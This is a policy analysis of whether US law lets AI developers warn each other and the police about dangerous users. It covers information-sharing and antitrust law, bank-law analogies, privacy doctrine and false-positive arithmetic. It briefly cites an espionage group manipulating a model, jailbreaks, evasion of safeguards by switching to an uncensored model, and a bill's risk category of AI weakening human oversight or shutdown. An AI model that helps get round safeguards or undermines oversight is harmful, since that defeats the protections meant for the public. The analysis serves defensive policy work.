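The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to giving developers general legal protection for sharing information. Before Congress passed it, a company that disclosed an attack risked shareholder lawsuits and antitrust scrutiny. The Act exempts information that a company shares with federal agencies from freedom of information requests and bars regulators from using it against the company. CNAS says companies get stronger protection, including from lawsuits over the sharing, when they use designated channels at the Department of Homeland Security. The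 Act also protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

The protection requires a cybersecurity threat, which the Act defines as an action that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the data on it. The definition excludes an action that only violates consumer terms of service.

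The Act plainly covers information about some AI misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign. Details of how the group attacked its victims' computers would be ordinary cyber threat information, even though an AI system did most of the attacking. But someone who asks a model about nerve agents, or a scammer who uses one to write love letters, threatens people rather than a computer system. A developer that bans either of them for breaking its rules cannot safely assume that the Act protects a warning to its rivals.

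It is unclear whether the law protects sharing information about distillation. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such as unusual query patterns, because companies do not know which AI matters the law covers. The Department of Homeland Security's guidance, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI.

The existing protection is temporary and has already lapsed twice. The Act first expired in September 2025, and Congress took over six weeks to revive it. That extension ran until January 30, 2026, and after another lapse of a few days, Congress extended the Act through September. A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

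Industry groups want Congress to renew the Act through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, and his demand had led to a stalemate by October (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The December deadline still stood on November 23 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

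A congressional staffer estimated that the law's expiry could cut the flow of cyber threat information by 80 to 90 percent. CNAS repeats this figure but gives no measurements from the weeks when the law had lapsed, which would be much better evidence. One of the three CNAS authors runs an organization that shares threat information. Some sharing would certainly continue under private contracts, as CNAS acknowledges.

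### Antitrust law and the Schiff-Banks bill

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers that exchange warnings are competitors sharing information, and if they agreed to refuse the same customer, that customer might call it a boycott. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the law is so unclear that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies about security. It adds that startups may find legal review even harder to afford.

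The evidence for this chilling effect comes largely from the companies and their employees, who would benefit from an exemption. Companies already share information through the FMF exchange, so antitrust law does not prevent all sharing. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, accepts that developers fear liability but thinks policymakers already have the tools to fix the problem. One such tool is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a proposed collaboration. ProMarket, which covers competition policy, recommends this process for an AI security coalition, partly to stop the coalition from becoming a front for a cartel.

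Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a statutory answer in July 2026. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about any of six risks:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing, distilling or deploying AI in a way that significantly threatens national security;
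- AI substantially helping someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure, with a significant impact on security or public health;
- AI substantially weakening people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down;
- AI improving itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes;
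- unauthorized access to AI that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The companies would have to share in good faith, and only an insubstantial part of the exchange could serve another purpose. The recipient would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information. The exemption for sharing would not cover price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of price information.

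The exemption would be an affirmative defense, so a rival or customer could still sue. The company would then have to raise the defense and prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. A cautious lawyer might still hesitate to approve sharing. Unlike the Section 314(b) safe harbor, the bill also covers only antitrust claims, so it would not protect the company if a banned customer sued for breach of contract or defamation.

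The different definitions lead to quite different results for different users:

| User | FMF agreement | 2015 Information Sharing Act | Schiff-Banks bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company distilling a model through fake accounts | Covered; members have shared such cases | Unclear | Covered if it seriously threatens national security or involves unauthorized access |
| A hacker using a model to attack a hospital's network | Probably covered, especially if the hacker uses a jailbreak | Covered | Probably covered |
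| A person asking for help to make a nerve agent, without a jailbreak | Unclear | Probably not covered | Covered if the model could substantially help |
| A romance scammer with an ordinary account | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

A separate clause of the bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI to reduce one of the six risks. This exception is much larger than the one for sharing, because rivals that jointly withhold a product restrict what customers can buy. Lawfare explains that a developer that pauses on its own raises little antitrust concern, since it has made no agreement, and that the antitrust risk grows as the commitment becomes more binding.

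The companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing before a joint delay. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their defense, or if the delay was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. Companies don't need the provisions on joint delays to warn a rival about a dangerous customer, and Congress could pass the sharing clause without them.

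Representative Bob Latta offered a similar text in the House in June, as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would require companies to notify both the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission of a joint delay. It would also give the government more power to intervene, because companies would lose their immunity if either the Attorney General or the Commission determined that they were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. Like the Senate bill, it would leave the burden of proof on the companies and would not cover the romance scammer.

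## Could Section 314 be adapted to people who misuse AI?

AI developers could use a version of Section 314(b) to warn each other about the few users they suspect of the worst crimes. The case for copying Section 314(a) is weaker, because an AI company often does not know its users' real names. Both approaches would expose innocent people to mistakes and would miss anyone who runs a model on their own computer.

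### Do banned users go to another developer?

de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the gap that sharing is supposed to close. A malicious user whom one developer bans can move to another model, or can spread the work over several models from the start so that no company sees enough to become suspicious. De Mello Barreto therefore wants a central reporting system that alerts other developers.

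The closest documented case is a covert influence campaign that OpenAI calls A2Z and shut down in 2024. The following year Anthropic exposed a campaign that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links to the same actor. OpenAI made the connection by reading Anthropic's public report, so a private warning might have let the companies make it sooner. But OpenAI does not say that its ban caused the actor to switch to Anthropic's models, and the actor may have been using both companies' models all along.

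In other cases, people used or asked about several models at once. OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and malware, and to ask what they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether they then used DeepSeek this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six groups that used its Claude models for work on conventional weapons. When Anthropic found that these groups also used other platforms, it shared its findings with its counterparts there. So developers already send some warnings about dangerous users, case by case. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often banned users move to other platforms.

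The best-known case of a banned user who came back involved only one developer. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company's reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" and had not alerted the police. After the ban, the shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed.

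Warning OpenAI's rivals would not have closed that second account, but the case shows how hard it is to recognize a returning user. OpenAI failed to do so with all its own data, and a rival with a few shared details would usually have less information. OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. This suggests that a search for a named suspect, as in Section 314(a), can work, but investigators first need a reason to ask about that person.

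The courts may establish why nobody told the police. Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended doing so and that its public relations officials overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that those officials played any part. The province is also suing the company (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

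### Which proposals actually draw on bank law?

The closest proposal to Section 314(b) covers biological design tools, the AI systems that scientists use to design proteins. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that a university or company vouch for each researcher who wants access. The platform hosting the tool would screen its output and watch for behavior that does not fit the researcher's stated purpose. A platform that revoked access for misuse would add the person or institution to a registry that other platforms could consult. The proposal cites information sharing between banks as a precedent.

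Feldman and colleagues argue that a platform may hesitate to ban a customer who can go to a competitor, and that a shared list makes the ban worth imposing. This is a good argument, but the list would also make a mistaken ban more harmful. A scientist could lose access to every major AI tool because one platform misunderstood an experiment.

De Mello Barreto also draws on bank law, but uses the Bank Secrecy Act's duties to keep records and report instead of Section 314. AI companies would keep certain records, and investigators would need legal process to see them. De Mello Barreto also considers requiring companies to report dangerous users they find without requiring them to look for any, but points out that companies may then stop looking to avoid having to report.

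Two other proposals only resemble the financial schemes. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI threat fusion center, modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, where developers and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information. Companies would contribute dangerous prompts and patterns of behavior but no identifiable user logs, and firewalls would keep law enforcement from getting the shared data. Developers could learn from the center what a weapons plot looks like, but not that a particular banned customer had just opened an account.

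*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a clearinghouse for evidence that a model has acquired a dangerous ability. The proposal is loosely based on how security researchers disclose software flaws, and it covers models rather than the people who use them.

The existing financial and AI schemes, and the Schiff-Banks antitrust bill, compare as follows:

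| | Who shares | What triggers sharing | Liability protection | Limits on use | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 314(a) | Investigators and financial institutions, through FinCEN | Reasonable suspicion of laundering or terrorism, based on credible evidence | Two federal privacy laws exempt the match report | Institutions keep the request confidential; a match is only a lead | FinCEN reviews each request; no judge |
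| Section 314(b) | Registered financial institutions | Suspected laundering or terrorism, including the proceeds of fraud | Safe harbor from federal, state and contract claims | Reporting crime, and decisions on accounts and transactions | FinCEN registration and bank examiners |
| JMLIT | Police, banks and other members | A case the National Crime Agency accepts, or a pattern of crime | Informing the agency does not breach a duty of confidence | Must serve the agency's functions; data protection law applies | The agency authorizes case referrals |
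| FMF agreement | Member companies | A model's flaw or dangerous ability, or a threat to the model | None against claims by outsiders | Nine safety and security purposes | Private agreement, with no regulator in charge |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Any companies or other non-federal bodies | One of six AI security risks | Antitrust claims only, and the company must prove its defense | Security purposes, with internal controls | Courts, after the fact |

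When an ordinary customer plans to hurt someone, AI developers lack the clear trigger and broad protection that Section 314(b) gives banks. The bill would create a trigger for the most serious cases, but not the broad protection.

### An invented bioweapon plot

Suppose Owen Marsh has a paid account with an AI developer called Juniper. Over three weeks he asks how to make an animal virus infect people and how to buy laboratory supplies without attracting attention. Juniper's software flags him, its specialists read the chats, and the company closes his account.

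In an AI version of Section 314(b), Juniper would then send other registered developers a few misuse indicators, meaning information that suggests someone is using an AI service to cause harm. These might be his email address, telephone number and a coded form of his payment card number, all marked "biological weapons" and given an expiry date. Juniper would not share the chats. A second developer, Larch, finds the same card on an account whose owner has been asking about ventilation in railway stations. Larch had seen nothing wrong with the questions, since an engineering student might ask them too. After the warning, its staff review the account and call Juniper.

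Under an AI version of Section 314(a), an FBI agent would certify to a central office that credible evidence connects Marsh to a plot. The office would send his name and identifiers to developers and cloud providers, which would search their account records and report only whether they had a match. The agent would need a warrant to read what Marsh wrote.

Investigators could also use a small vetted group like JMLIT, which might suit an industry where a few companies run the most capable models. Investigators could describe the suspected plot in detail and ask members to look for signs of it. This could uncover accomplices whose names investigators don't know, but developers would have to search the chats of many people who aren't suspected of anything.

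A cloud provider could contribute different information depending on what it sells. If Marsh rents a server and runs his own model on it, the provider knows how he pays, where he logs in from and how much computing power he uses, but ordinarily does not see his prompts. If the provider runs the model for him, it may be able to inspect his prompts, depending on its contract and settings. If he uses an app from a small company that rents a cloud model, the provider may know the company but not Marsh. The FBI could therefore use a cloud provider's match to learn where to send a warrant, but the match would rarely reveal a plot.

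### Where AI companies differ from banks

A bank must verify who its customers are, but an AI service may ask for little more than an email address or phone number. Marsh could return with a new address and a borrowed card, and a search for his name would miss him. Shared details can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic found that a criminal group had stolen a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. If a developer had shared the details registered to that key, it would have identified the victim of the theft as the attacker.

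Developers could check users' identities, at least for the riskiest tools. Feldman and colleagues point out that the general public has many uses for a chatbot, but few people outside research institutions need to design proteins. Checks on those few seem proportionate. Requiring a passport from every chatbot user would do far more harm, because some people would stop asking about illness, debt and violent partners.

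In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report some foreign customers who train large AI models. The rule was still a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it but left in place his own 2021 order, which called for the identity checks. Even if finalized, the rule would not have required providers to identify American customers or set up any information sharing between companies.

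The law also defines what banks are looking for. Money laundering is a crime with a list of underlying offenses, whereas "misuse" often means whatever a developer's terms of service prohibit. Many suspicious requests are ambiguous. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Anthropic caught a Russia-based buyer of military and civilian goods whose requests for quotes and supplier lists each looked ordinary.

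Biology is even harder. Anthropic's September 2026 report included five cases of researchers whose work could have contributed to biological weapons, and the company banned the associated accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions, partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A competitor that receives only an email address and a label will know even less about a user's aims than a company that can read the chats.

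One answer is to limit sharing to suspected crimes that the law already defines. Developing a biological weapon is a federal crime, and Congress could allow sharing only when someone is suspected of that offense. This would exclude political speech, sexual content and ordinary rule-breaking. It would also exclude romance scams, which probably harm far more people in a typical year than bioterrorism does. That omission seems acceptable at the start, since Congress could add fraud later if the scheme worked well.

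### What the law says about private chats

A chat with an AI can reveal more than a bank statement, which might show that someone paid a clinic but not their symptoms, their fears, or what they have not told their family. Two bodies of US law affect who may see these chats.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) restricts companies' access to users' communications. De Mello Barreto lists several exceptions, including the user's consent, the ordinary course of business and the protection of the provider's own property. Companies usually rely on their privacy policies for consent, though whether this is legally sufficient is often disputed. ECPA also treats customer records, such as names and payment details, differently from the content of communications. A provider may generally give customer records to anyone except a government body. Developers therefore face less legal risk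 if they share identifiers without chats, but their own privacy promises and state or foreign law may still restrict such sharing, which is why they would want a safe harbor.

ECPA has an emergency exception that allows, but does not require, a provider to give police a user's messages if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury. The exception suits a threatened shooting better than a weapon that might take a year to build. Juniper could be fairly sure of Marsh's intentions and still doubt that the situation was an emergency.

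Companies also set their own thresholds for referring users to the police. By February 2026 OpenAI had loosened its criteria to cover users who never mention a target or a date, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the shooter's first account. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) calls for AI companies to be more open about how they handle such cases, rather than to refer more of them.

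The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits what the government can demand. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that surveillance counts as a search when it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that people have no such expectation in their bank records, because they have shared the information with the bank. On that reasoning, chatbot users have no such expectation in what they type, because they have shared it with the company that runs the chatbot.

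Later courts have given digital records more protection. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court gave emails stored by a provider more protection than business records get. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended the Fourth Amendment to the location records that telephone companies hold. The Court considered how revealing the records were, how much they covered, and whether people could avoid creating them. De Mello Barreto thinks that chats raise concerns on all three counts. The third concern is the weakest for now, because a person chooses to type a question, while a phone reports its location automatically.

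If courts follow *Carpenter*, the government probably could not make developers search everyone's chats for signs of a plot without much stronger safeguards than those that apply to banks. A request to check account records for one named suspect would be closer to *Miller*. Voluntary warnings between developers raise fewer constitutional problems because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. That could change if officials pressed companies so hard that they were in effect searching for the government. Appeals courts have upheld the duty to report child sexual abuse material because companies remain free not to look for it.

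De Mello Barreto suggests further protections, including deleting the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserves it, banning its use for lesser crimes, and giving people a right to sue over improper sharing. Users also need a way to appeal, which Section 314 does not give bank customers. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700 of them. Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with weapons, and some wrongly banned users will not have appealed. Still, if Anthropic had immediately sent every ban to its competitors, it would have had to withdraw at least that many warnings. An appeal has to reach every company that received the warning, and users can only appeal once they know about the warning. The police may have good reason to delay telling them, but not to keep the warning secret permanently.

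### How many innocent people would a list include?

Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. If its detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else, it flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

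Specialists then review the flagged accounts. If they keep 80% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, 72 attackers and 100 innocent people remain. Even after a review this good, most of the people on the list are innocent, and 28 attackers are not on it.

Now suppose the developer sends the list to five others, and everyone on it has an account with all five:

| What the five developers do | Attackers' accounts closed | Innocent people's accounts closed |
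|---|---|---|
| Close every listed account | 360 | 500 |
| Review each account first, with the same accuracy as before | 288 | 5 |

The second policy looks far better, but the figure of five is too low because it assumes that each company's mistakes are independent. The innocent people wrongly flagged by the first review are the ones whose behavior looks most alarming, such as vaccine researchers who work on dangerous viruses, and they are likely to alarm the next reviewer too. The true number would be between five and 500, and closer to 500 if reviewers treat a competitor's ban as evidence in itself.

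A narrow trigger protects privacy, but it also raises the share of flags that are false because the crimes it covers are rarer. With ten attackers instead of 100, the same detector and reviewers would produce a list of about seven attackers and 100 innocent people. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says more generally that many measures against misuse would probably also flag legitimate activity.

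Stopping a pandemic might justify wrongly closing a few hundred accounts, but giving the police an innocent person's name as a suspected bioterrorist, or cutting a biologist off from every tool in the field, is much worse than closing one account. A warning should therefore lead only to a review, and a developer should need evidence from its own service before it closes the account. Singapore's banks already work under a similar rule. Companies should also record where each warning came from, so that one suspicion repeated by five developers is not mistaken for five independent reports.

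### Models outside any network

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. No company can then see the requests or close the user's account. The China-based group that used Claude to build software for attacking air defenses also ran a model on its internal network. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, describes someone who gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

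Sharing would still matter as long as the best hosted models can do dangerous things that downloadable ones cannot. Marsh might have to settle for a weaker model, make more mistakes, and spend longer on work that someone could notice. But sharing would help less as downloadable models improve, and if a ban pushes him offline, developers can no longer see what he is doing. If the FBI is already investigating, it may prefer that Juniper leave his account open and block only the dangerous answers, as detectives sometimes want a bank to keep a launderer's account open.
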